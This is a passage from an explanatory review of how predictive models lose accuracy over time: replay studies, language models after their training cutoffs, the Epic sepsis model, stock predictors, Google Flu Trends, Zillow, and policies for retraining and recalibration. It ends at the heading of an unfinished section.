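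The table also shows that much of the contrast comes from size, since the two large networks differ by only about 1.5 points. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the families for capacity and that the smallest plain and convolutional networks decay less than larger ones. They ran no significance tests and advise readers to trust patterns across families more than the ranking of individual models.

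The average over a century also hides that accuracy loss on these portraits depended more on which years followed the training data than on how many had passed. Convolutional networks trained on portraits through 1944 lost about 17 points on later years, and the frozen encoders, supposedly steadier, lost 21. With training through 1978, every family of models did better on later portraits than on those from 1978 itself. The large convolutional network scored 86% on that year and 91% on the years after it.

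The pattern is similar for product reviews. Models predicted star ratings from the text of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and were scored by squared error averaged equally over the five ratings, so lower is better. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, were among the models that fitted the training period most closely, with errors as low as 0.68, but their errors also rose most on later reviews, by up to 0.13. A simple network that ignores word order started at about 0.76 and worsened by 0.08 or 0.09. Among models trained only on the first half of 2014, the recurrent networks ended up behind the simple ones. On average over all training cutoffs, however, they stayed ahead, and a small transformer had the best score on later reviews (0.78). The transformer, which relates all the words of a text to one another, had also fitted the training period closely.

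The third task was sorting papers from the preprint server arXiv into seven subjects. Most model families began with an AUROC of 97% or 98% and lost only about 3 points between 2000 and 2025. Two frozen encoders lost 6.5 and 7.3 points. One of them, DeBERTa-v3, had been the steadiest model in the study on the review task, which suggests that a model's robustness on one task is a poor guide to its robustness on another.

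The small loss on arXiv may be partly due to leakage from later data. All the text models that Holzinger and Colletti trained used the output of RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, which they note had already learned the vocabulary of the later papers. A network "trained through 2005" on top of it therefore used information that wasn't available in 2005. A replay of 1944 on portraits has the same problem if it uses an encoder trained on modern photographs. Replays that include pretrained parts can understate how fast a model would have lost accuracy.

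### Old models and harder data

In the invented matrix at the start of this section, the accuracy of the model trained through 2021 falls from 92% to 84% by 2024. Retraining could recover only 3 of those 8 points, because a model trained through 2024 gets only 87% on the same applicants. The other 5 points are lost because these applicants are harder to judge.

Iovine and colleagues base their measures on this comparison. They divide an old model's accuracy on a later period by the accuracy of the same method trained on that period, then average the ratios over several years ahead. In the invented example, the ratio for 2024 is 84/87, or 97%. In their version of the yearbook data, which starts in 1930, one model from around 1970 scored 99% on its own period and 77% on later ones. Its ratio was about 90%, so freshly trained models would have averaged only about 86%. By this estimate, about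 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder portraits and 9 from the model's age. Plots of the data are consistent with this estimate, because male and female portraits form separate clusters in the 1950s and early 1960s and overlap increasingly in later decades.

Another suggested explanation for some of the gap is delay. A method that keeps learning from new data needs time to adapt to a change, so a test soon after the change can make a method that adapts slowly look like one that has failed to adapt. The experiments don't establish how much of the usual gap this explains, but they show that methods differ in how well they hold up. On satellite images, one system had the highest accuracy in its own period (32.8%) but on later data reached only 63% of the accuracy that fresh training would have achieved, while another started at 30.8% and reached 80%.

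These ratios understate how much an old model has declined when the period has too little data to train the new model well. Iovine and colleagues also report that significant drift appears after about six years for most methods on satellite images, and they take this as a common limit. But they could look only six years ahead, and they recorded a value of seven for any model that had not drifted by then. For the method they describe in detail, eight of the ten models got that value, so the six-year figure mostly reflects the length of the test.

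### Suicide-risk models by age

A clinical study uses the same comparison with a fresh model. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts within a year among mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. They trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and tested them on later years. They defined ageing as the share of a fresh model's advantage over guessing that an old model loses:

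ageing = (AUROC of fresh model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of fresh model − 0.5)

A standard model trained on all the records available at the time lost 5.1% of its AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance, after two years and 12.1% after eight. If its AUROC was 0.80 when fresh, it would have fallen to about 0.785 and then 0.764. Models trained on a single year's records lost more than 17% after eight years. More history evidently helped here, although the theory of drift gives reasons to discard old data.

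The researchers then tested the models trained in Boston at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. They compared old and new Boston models there to separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of moving it to a different health system. The single-year models' accuracy fell 11.5% in two years.

Averaging the curves hides a sudden change in accuracy. On patients from 2020, the standard model had an AUROC of 0.888 when trained on records through 2019, but 0.824 when trained on records through 2015. Between those two cutoffs, hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnostic codes. A model's age is a rough measure of how much has changed since it was trained, and one change of coding can matter more than several years without major changes.

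Xiong and colleagues ran the study to test their own method, which combines models from past years and optimises for the worst plausible mixture of them. Its AUROC fell by 2.6% over two years, the smallest drop of any method tested, and by 7.7% over eight. Another cautious method lost only 5.2% over eight years, but it started with a much lower AUROC, so its stability was of little use. The study measured only how well the models ranked patients. Because the researchers sampled 20 patients without an attempt for every patient with one, the proportion of cases was the same every year, and the results can't show whether the forecast probabilities would have stayed calibrated.

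Models based on other clinical records have declined more slowly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, describes models that predict hospital deaths. They were built from 1.83 million Maryland discharge records and remained effective for over a year before declining gradually.

### Language models and changing prompts

A language model can become less accurate over time, either because people start asking it for different things or because the facts it learned go out of date.

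Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how requests change over time, using real prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They split the prompts into 12 equal periods and trained two versions of the same starting model, one on prompts and answers up to an earlier period and the other on those up to and including the test period. Both versions answered new prompts from the test period, and GPT-4o picked the better answer. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions.

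The study's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of these contests that the version with mismatched training lost, averaged over differences in time, user group and place. It does not measure how far quality fell. For differences in time alone, the older version lost 44%, won 37% and tied 16%. Leaving out ties, the newer version won about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The loss rate did tend to rise with the gap between training and test.

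Training on data from different users or regions hurt performance far more than training on older data. Versions trained on one group of users and tested on another lost 87% of contests, and those trained on one region and tested on another lost 88%. The design of the tests explains part of this difference. In the tests across time, the two versions were trained on data from overlapping periods, and only a fraction of the newer version's data came from the test period, whereas in the other tests the training data came from entirely different groups. The size of the shift in prompts predicted the loss in performance poorly, since by the researchers' main measure the prompts differed slightly less between user groups than between periods.

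### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model's knowledge comes mostly from text gathered before a cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX*, a 2026 paper on historical language models, credits Lazaridou and others (2021) with finding that language models do worse on later text. The researchers also found that making a model larger does not by itself fix the problem.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably in advance, and scores each answer from 0 to 2. Scores usually drop sharply at a cutoff, but they often drop partway much earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's declared cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but doesn't indicate the first, almost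 two years earlier. One likely reason for the earlier drop is that the web contains less text about recent events than it eventually will.

Some of the drop comes from refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about the latest period, which is better than inventing an answer. An outdated answer with no warning is more dangerous. When Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action, it relied on older and laxer American standards and didn't mention a limit that the European Union had adopted in February 2024. This is a clear example of concept drift. *Asking For An Old Friend*, a 2026 paper on legal questions, recounts a test of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed with new evidence. The models' performance fell sharply, and they often gave the old answer.

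*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested models with various training cutoffs on about 31,500 questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. A model can answer from memory about events before its cutoff but must predict later ones. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-4's accuracy on the four-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and about 19% a year after it. But on true-or-false questions its accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff than before, and GPT-3.5 barely changed at its own cutoff on the four-choice questions. Refusals counted as wrong answers, which pushed two models below the level of guessing.

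Giving the models recent news articles often improved their accuracy but did not stop the decline. Even when given the article that contained the answer, most did slightly worse on later articles. Dai and colleagues take this to mean that the models' understanding of language and the world had become outdated. It could equally mean that the later questions were harder. Accuracy dropped faster after September 2021 for all the models, including those trained on data from well after that date, and in autumn 2024 the researchers changed which models wrote the questions. Testing a more recently trained model on the same questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

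Models may not lose accuracy after their training cutoff on questions that require reasoning. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers, each needing at least five steps to solve. Eight models scored about 2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs than on those from earlier papers. The researchers also blanked out words in abstracts from the same collection and asked three of the models to fill them in. Accuracy on this task fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. The models had lost some ability to recall particular texts but showed no detectable loss in their ability to work through problems.

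*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (November 2026) tested six language models on ranking possible targets for new drugs, using decisions from 2021 to 2026. It found no significant yearly trend in AUROC under any of four conditions. A different measure, adjusted for the number of candidates, fell by about 0.01 a year under two of the conditions. This fall would have looked like decay in the models without a comparison, but it was not significantly different from that of a simple baseline using the history of past trials, so the researchers did not attribute it to the models.

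Language models are also hard to test fairly on past events. One can't test how a current model would have forecast 2015, because its training data includes text about that year. The solution is to train models from scratch on text published before a given date. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small models trained this way, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, but such models are far weaker than the ones people use.

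### Reactions and missing records

A replay tests a model on records that the model had no part in producing. The bank's records from 2022 show how applicants and loan officers behaved under the system the bank used then. If the bank had used the new model instead, it would have approved different people, and some applicants would have learned what improved their chances. The lender who judged by footwear would get excellent results in a replay, because nobody in the old records had yet bought Oxford shoes to get a loan.

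Hospital records raise a similar problem because they contain the decisions of doctors and nurses as well as the condition of patients. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites evidence from about 42.9 million hospitalisations that models using only administrative data and the activity of care teams performed nearly as well as models with full records, despite having no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. A model can thus predict that a patient will deteriorate largely because a worried doctor has already acted. Such a model scores well in a replay because doctors acted in every year of the file. If staff began waiting for the model's warning before acting, that signal would disappear, and a replay of the old file could not show how accurate the model would then be.

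A replay can also use only outcomes that someone recorded, so it leaves out the applicants a bank refused. Dai and colleagues note a similar limit in their own test. They drew their questions from news reports, and there may be no report of an event that many people expected but that never happened.

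## What has happened to models in real use?

Most published evidence on models in real use comes from hospitals and financial markets. It can reveal problems that a replay misses, such as a model that doesn't predict what its users need.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

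Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and 12% of those it flagged had sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

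The model had been on the market for about a year, so age is an unlikely explanation. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave another in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

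Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model's accuracy depended on what doctors had already done. On 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, its AUROC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had started tests or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Hospitals were already using this model, which had the problem described at the end of the previous section. Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that organisations with other workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Both could be right, since even a late alert may help on a ward where staff recognise sepsis but are slow to treat it.

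The timing of alerts was also poor in two public emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, only 550 (10%) developed it within six hours after an alert. When an alert and sepsis occurred in the same visit, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

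Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built from decision trees and adjustable to each hospital's records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same patients in four health systems and found that the new one did better at every site.

| Version and test | Patients | AUROC |
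|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's figure | Epic's own tests | 0.76–0.83 |
| Version 1, Wong, Otles and colleagues | Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| Version 1 before treatment, Kamran and colleagues | Michigan, 2018–2020 | 0.47 |
| Version 1, Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, Epic's figure | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Version 2, Wong, Currey and colleagues | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82–0.92 |

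The second version also stayed at 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The comparison may somewhat overstate its advantage, because staff saw its alerts but not those of the first version, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. However, the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change at any site. The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet.

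Even with a good AUROC, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, nearly all of them false, to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong.

These results don't show that the first version got worse with age. Its defect was there from the start, and its accuracy varied far more between hospitals than between years. In August 2025, three years after the better version came out, more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

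### COVID-19

In spring 2020, news reports said that sudden changes in shopping had disrupted some models for managing inventory and detecting fraud. Few companies published figures on how their models performed before and after the changes. Hospitals published more, but even their figures often don't show why performance changed.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

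The study did not measure accuracy, so the increase in alerts does not show that the model got worse. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the number of patients fell by 35%. If the missing patients had all been healthier ones and the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share of patients with alerts would still have risen to 14%. Alerts actually rose to 1,363 a day, and some of the extra ones may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. Covariate shift could explain the whole change. Concept drift is also plausible, because a severe viral infection can resemble bacterial sepsis but call for different treatment.

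Models built for COVID-19 also had problems. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, deaths came to 65% of the number forecast, but in a new group the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189%. Another model, for diagnosing COVID-19, had mediocre but fairly steady performance. Its AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use and stayed between 0.66 and 0.74, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

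### Risk scores that kept their ranking

EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery score from the first section, continued to rank patients well but increasingly overestimated their risk of death. Models of kidney injury in US Veterans Affairs hospitals showed the same pattern. Researchers built them from 2003 admissions, using methods from logistic regression to neural networks, and tested them on patients through 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%.

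Data from an intensive-care registry in Silesia, Poland, suggest why rankings hold up. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compares patients from different periods between 2010 and 2020. Of 37 risk factors, 15 had a significantly different association with death in the later years, even after adjustment for the others. A model fitted to the earlier patients still ranked the later ones as well as before, because the changes partly cancelled each other out. The overall level of risk did change, but one can correct for that by adjusting a single number in the model.

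EuroSCORE II is the best-documented case here of a model in clinical use that kept its accuracy for years without retraining. It was introduced in 2012 because the original EuroSCORE had drifted. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, followed it through 103,404 Dutch operations between 2013 and 2019. Its quarterly AUROC stayed between 0.82 and 0.89, although the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%.

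Its forecasts were too high throughout. Average forecast mortality ranged from 3.4% to 4.2% over the quarters, while actual mortality ranged from 1.9% to 3.6%. The gap showed no substantial trend, so it is better described as a poor fit to Dutch patients than as drift. A national correction might not suit every hospital, because an earlier study of one Dutch centre found that the score underestimated deaths there.

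Other models last because people maintain them. The Veterans Affairs system has used a model since 2005 to compare death rates across its hospitals, and *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* explains that staff recalibrate it every year. Without recalibration, any general improvement in care would make all the hospitals look better than expected. The model has also gained new variables and now covers all inpatients instead of only those in intensive care, so Veterans Affairs has kept a procedure more than a fixed rule.

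### Published stock-market predictors

Trading rules are the most literal example of strategies learned from history. A researcher publishes a finding that shares with some feature, such as a low price relative to the company's assets, earned higher returns in past decades. Investors can then buy shares with that feature and bet against those without it.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors of stock returns. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the top fifth of stocks and betting against the bottom fifth, then compared the returns across three periods.

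| Period | Average return (original sample = 100) | What could have lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 100 | |
| After the sample, before publication | 74 | Luck in the original sample |
| After publication | 42 | The same luck, and investors using the predictor |

The middle period, after the sample ends but before publication, separates the two explanations. A predictor that looked good by chance should do worse as soon as the sample ends, whether or not anyone has read about it, so the 26% drop before publication is an estimate of how much of the original return was luck. The estimate is probably too high, because some investors will have seen drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 points to investors who learned of the predictor and traded on it, which reduced the profit. Returns fell less among stocks that are costly or risky to trade, which is consistent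 with their explanation.

The first drop occurs because the rule was never as good as it looked, so it involves no shift. The second is concept drift caused by the rule's own users. When they buy the stocks it favours, prices rise in advance, so the same feature no longer predicts the same return.

Later researchers disagreed about how much of the original evidence was sound. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 predictors with methods that give little weight to very small companies, and 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, followed the original methods more closely and reproduced nearly all the predictors for which the original papers had shown clear evidence. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a predictor can work only among very small companies,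 and the 452 predictors included variables that nobody had shown to work. In an earlier paper, Chen and Zimmermann estimated that selective publication had inflated returns by about 12%, well under McLean and Pontiff's upper limit.

The explanation for the second drop also has less support outside the United States. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the Globe*, examined 241 predictors in 39 markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Perhaps arbitrage is harder elsewhere, or American returns fell partly for reasons unrelated to publication, such as cheaper trading.

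Even when a predictor's return persists, trading costs can make it unusable. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, Chen and Velikov subtracted trading costs, adjusted for the effects of publication and modern markets, and found that the average predictor returned about 0.04% a month.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating the current level of flu in the United States from searches. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), based on visits to doctors, arrived a week or two late. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with past CDC figures and kept the 45 that best predicted those figures. On held-out data, the correlation between the estimates and the official figures averaged 0.97.

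Google Flu Trends had failed before it greatly overestimated the 2012–13 flu season, the failure it is known for. It missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, and Google then rebuilt it. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that the rebuilt version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also showed that a simple projection from CDC figures several weeks old would have been more accurate.

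Part of the problem was present from the start, because with 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points, many terms will match by chance, and others will match because they are popular in winter. Lazer and colleagues think concept drift made it worse, as Google changed its search page to suggest more health-related searches, which changed how search counts related to flu levels. That is plausible, but outsiders couldn't test it properly because Google never published the full list of terms. Combining the search data with the delayed CDC data still gave better estimates than either alone. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

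### Zillow's home-buying program

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the program and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter, and its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices.

Zillow's home-buying program depended on forecasting what a home would sell for several months later. That was harder than producing the Zestimate, the online estimate that many accounts say had failed. Price growth slowed during 2021 after an exceptional rise, so the same house no longer gained as much value between purchase and sale. This concept drift was fairly modest, since national prices were still rising.

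Management decisions made the damage worse. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, so it held many unsold homes when its forecasts proved too high. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that managers had also raised offers above the model's figures to buy more homes. If so, the loss can't be used to measure the model's error. Another problem, which tests on past sales could not reveal, was that owners choose which offers to accept. They know their homes better than a model does and are most likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a buyer whose errors average zero across all homes will still overpay for the ones it gets.

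One company's exit is weak evidence about pricing models in general. Opendoor, a larger rival, kept buying homes through the same months, although it also lost heavily when mortgage rates rose in 2022.

### How often anyone checks

Zillow and Google Flu Trends are well known because they failed in public. Researchers rarely write papers about models that keep working, and a company whose model is slowly getting worse has little reason to publish the figures. The stock-market studies largely avoid this bias because share prices are public and anyone can track every published predictor, though private trading rules remain unseen. For most other models, the cases above don't show how common failure is.

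Hospitals often don't know how well their own models perform. MedTech Dive reported that in a 2023 survey, about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical models after launch, finds that few studies provide direct evidence from live monitoring, and that these are mostly from rich countries and disproportionately in radiology.

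Makers of medical AI tools seldom plan to monitor them after release either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had such a plan. FDA guidelines recommend continued evaluation of medical software, including monitoring in real use. Guidance issued in December 2024 also lets manufacturers get specified updates approved in advance if they describe how they will test them. In September 2025 the agency was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in practice.

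The Mayo Clinic formed a team in 2019 to bring its own radiology algorithms into use, but *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) says serious monitoring began only in spring 2024. The team now watches 17 algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Two of them had stopped running. In one case, somebody had changed the text label on a type of scan, so the system no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to the computer systems had stopped images from reaching the algorithm. A study of accuracy would have missed both faults, because an algorithm that doesn't run produces no results to check.

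Staff also make up for models' failures, so the failures don't show in the final results. When Mayo's algorithm for outlining arteries in the head and neck produced nothing, specialists drew the outlines by hand. Patients still got their images, but the median time to prepare them rose from 19 minutes to 44.

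## Does retraining keep a model valid?

When a model is losing accuracy, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer records. An organisation can do this on a fixed schedule, when an alarm signals a possible change, or continuously, with a small update after every new outcome.

### Schedules, alarms and continuous updates

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run gave a simple linear classifier a stream of cases in which the relation between inputs and outcomes began to change halfway through. The streams came from artificial data, network traffic labeled harmless or malicious, and loans from the American lender LendingClub. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use until its replacement was ready. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold. The other, called ADWIN, went off when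 the error rates on older and newer cases differed by more than chance would explain.

| Policy | Artificial data | Network traffic | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 51% | 29% | 49% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61% | 76% | 67% |
| Retrain when ADWIN detects a change | 58% | 71% | 69% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 66% | 84% | 70% |
| Update continuously, never retrain | 77% | 96% | 72% |

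The figures are average accuracies after the change. On the artificial data, the schedule beat both alarms by 9 to 16 points when the change was sudden or gradual. When the data switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, the threshold alarm led by 4 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The alarms did worse mostly because they triggered retraining at the wrong times or too rarely. The classifier's normal error rate was about 24% and the threshold was 27%, so random fluctuations could set off the alarm. In the runs with the shortest delay, these false alarms used up every retraining before the change came. A longer delay raised accuracy from 49% to 72% after a sudden change, because no retraining could start while another was under way, which left some for later. ADWIN was not sensitive enough, and under gradual change it used only 30% of its allowed retrainings.

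A better alarm might have beaten the schedule. Dasari put every change at the midpoint, so an evenly spaced schedule always had about half its retrainings left when the change came. The study did not test combinations, such as a schedule with extra retraining after an alarm.

When the model was also updated continuously, none of 54 comparisons between retraining policies showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. But in these simulations the true outcome arrived immediately after each prediction, whereas a bank that makes two-year loans would be updating its model on people who applied two years ago. Dasari also warns that deep neural networks may respond differently from a linear model.

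### Weighing accuracy against cost

Retraining takes staff time as well as computing time, because staff must collect and check the data, test the new model and often get it approved. In the invented accuracy table from the section on replay tests, a bank that replaced its 2021 model at the start of 2024 with one trained through 2023 would raise its accuracy that year from 84% to 86%. With 100,000 applicants and a cost of £200 per error, this would save £400,000, so retraining would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

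Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the trade-off as a total cost:

total cost = α · (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in all periods

α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong. The method fits a simple regression to the accuracy of past models at different ages. It then uses the regression to forecast the accuracy of the current model and of possible replacements, and retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without it. The method had the lowest cost on six of seven data sets and the second lowest, by a small margin, on the other.

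One of these tasks was to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. When the penalty for retraining was low (α = 0.1), a planner with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83% accuracy. When the penalty was high (α = 0.9), the same planner would never have retrained and would have reached 66%. The forecasting method retrained 2.5 times at the low penalty and 0.1 times at the high one. An ADWIN alarm led to retraining about once in both cases, because its trigger does not depend on the penalty. The forecasts are learned from past data, so they depend on past patterns of decay continuing.

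Alarms can save energy if they suit the data. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict failures of hard disks and computing jobs. The best alarm for each data set matched the accuracy of retraining on a schedule while using about 40% less energy on Alibaba's job records, 10% less on Google's and 7% less on the disk records. But another alarm missed the change in Alibaba's data, which left the model's AUROC at least 4% lower. Two alarms went off so often on Google's data that they used more energy than the schedule. The researchers could identify the best alarm only after seeing the results, so a company choosing one in advance should expect to save less.

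Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, treat steady performance as a goal in its own right. A lender may have to get its approval rules signed off again after a sudden change in scores, even if the new scores are better. They measured volatility as the sum of the average yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error, and they assigned a penalty of 5 units to retraining and 1 to recalibration. They tested on 1.35 million loans, evaluating each year from 2010 to 2018 separately.

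| Policy | Average AUROC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Intervene past set thresholds | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The threshold policy acted only when the inputs had changed enough, and in some cases only if performance had also fallen. In nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice. It achieved over half of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. Its total cost of 12 units apparently includes the initial training, since the retraining and recalibrations account for only 7.

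The evidence that it was also steadier is weak. The uncertainty ranges for volatility overlap almost completely, and Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same nine years on which they report the results. The volatility measure counts improvements as instability, so a model that was equally bad every year would get a perfect score. When they counted only declines, yearly retraining did better. The simulation also assumes that one year's loan outcomes are known in time to update the model for the next year, when many of those loans would still be running.

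### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration adjusts a model's forecast probabilities without changing the order in which it ranks cases. It is enough when the ranking is still good but the forecasts are too high or too low, as with EuroSCORE and the kidney-injury models in the previous section. It also takes far less data than training a new model. In the loan example under label shift, the bank needs only the new overall default rate to correct every forecast. If that rate were 10%, the bank could estimate it from 1,000 recent outcomes with a standard error of about one percentage point.

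Recalibration can even repair some concept drift. After the credit bureau changed its definition of a missed payment, the flagged applicants were still the riskier group (30% against 17.5%), so recalibration could give each group the right forecast. The bank would then approve everyone and make 200 errors instead of 280. If the flagged applicants had become the safer group, recalibration could not have ranked the two groups correctly.

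In the loan study by Rahman and Tabassum, yearly recalibration reduced the calibration error almost as much as yearly retraining did, at a fifth of the cost, but it left the AUROC at 0.608. It also made performance less steady from year to year. Each recalibration fitted a flexible curve to the previous year's outcomes, so it may have partly fitted noise. Adjusting a single number, or recalibrating less often, would reduce that risk.

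### All history or a recent window

Someone retraining a model must decide how much old data to include. In the theory of drift, including more old data reduces sampling error but adds outdated records. Experiments show that either effect can matter more.

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, trained models for eight medical tasks, using either all past records or only the four most recent periods. As the models aged, those trained on all the records generally performed better. The exception was predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in national CDC data, where models trained on the recent window performed better at every age. Conditions in that data set changed from month to month, and it had 941,140 patients and few input variables, so even a short window held plenty of data.

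Zhou and colleagues tested why more history helped elsewhere by taking random samples of the full history that were the same size as the recent window. On four tasks the advantage disappeared, so it had come from having more data. More history helped with lung cancer records for another reason. In 1988 the cancer registries introduced new codes for how far a tumour had spread, which they dropped in 2003. Models trained only on years with these codes relied on them and lost much of their accuracy once they were gone. Models also trained on earlier years could use other variables instead.

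The choice also depends on how often the builder will retrain. On intensive-care, liver-transplant and chest X-ray data, training on the recent window worked as well as training on the full history, or slightly better, while the model was new, but the full history did better once the model had aged. Xiong and colleagues, however, found that more history helped even new models of suicide risk. Models trained on all years up to the present averaged an AUROC of 0.800 on patients from their final training year, compared with 0.763 for models trained on that year alone.

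For the models that predict computer failures, training only on a recent window of data reduced the energy for scheduled retraining by almost 25%. It changed the AUROC by at most about 1.5%, raising it on one data set and lowering it on another. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), a model trained on the latest 100 cases adapted fastest to a sudden change, but one trained on the latest 2,000 eventually became more accurate. A compromise is to keep all the data but give older cases less weight, and *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a way to estimate the weights.

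### When the model changes the data

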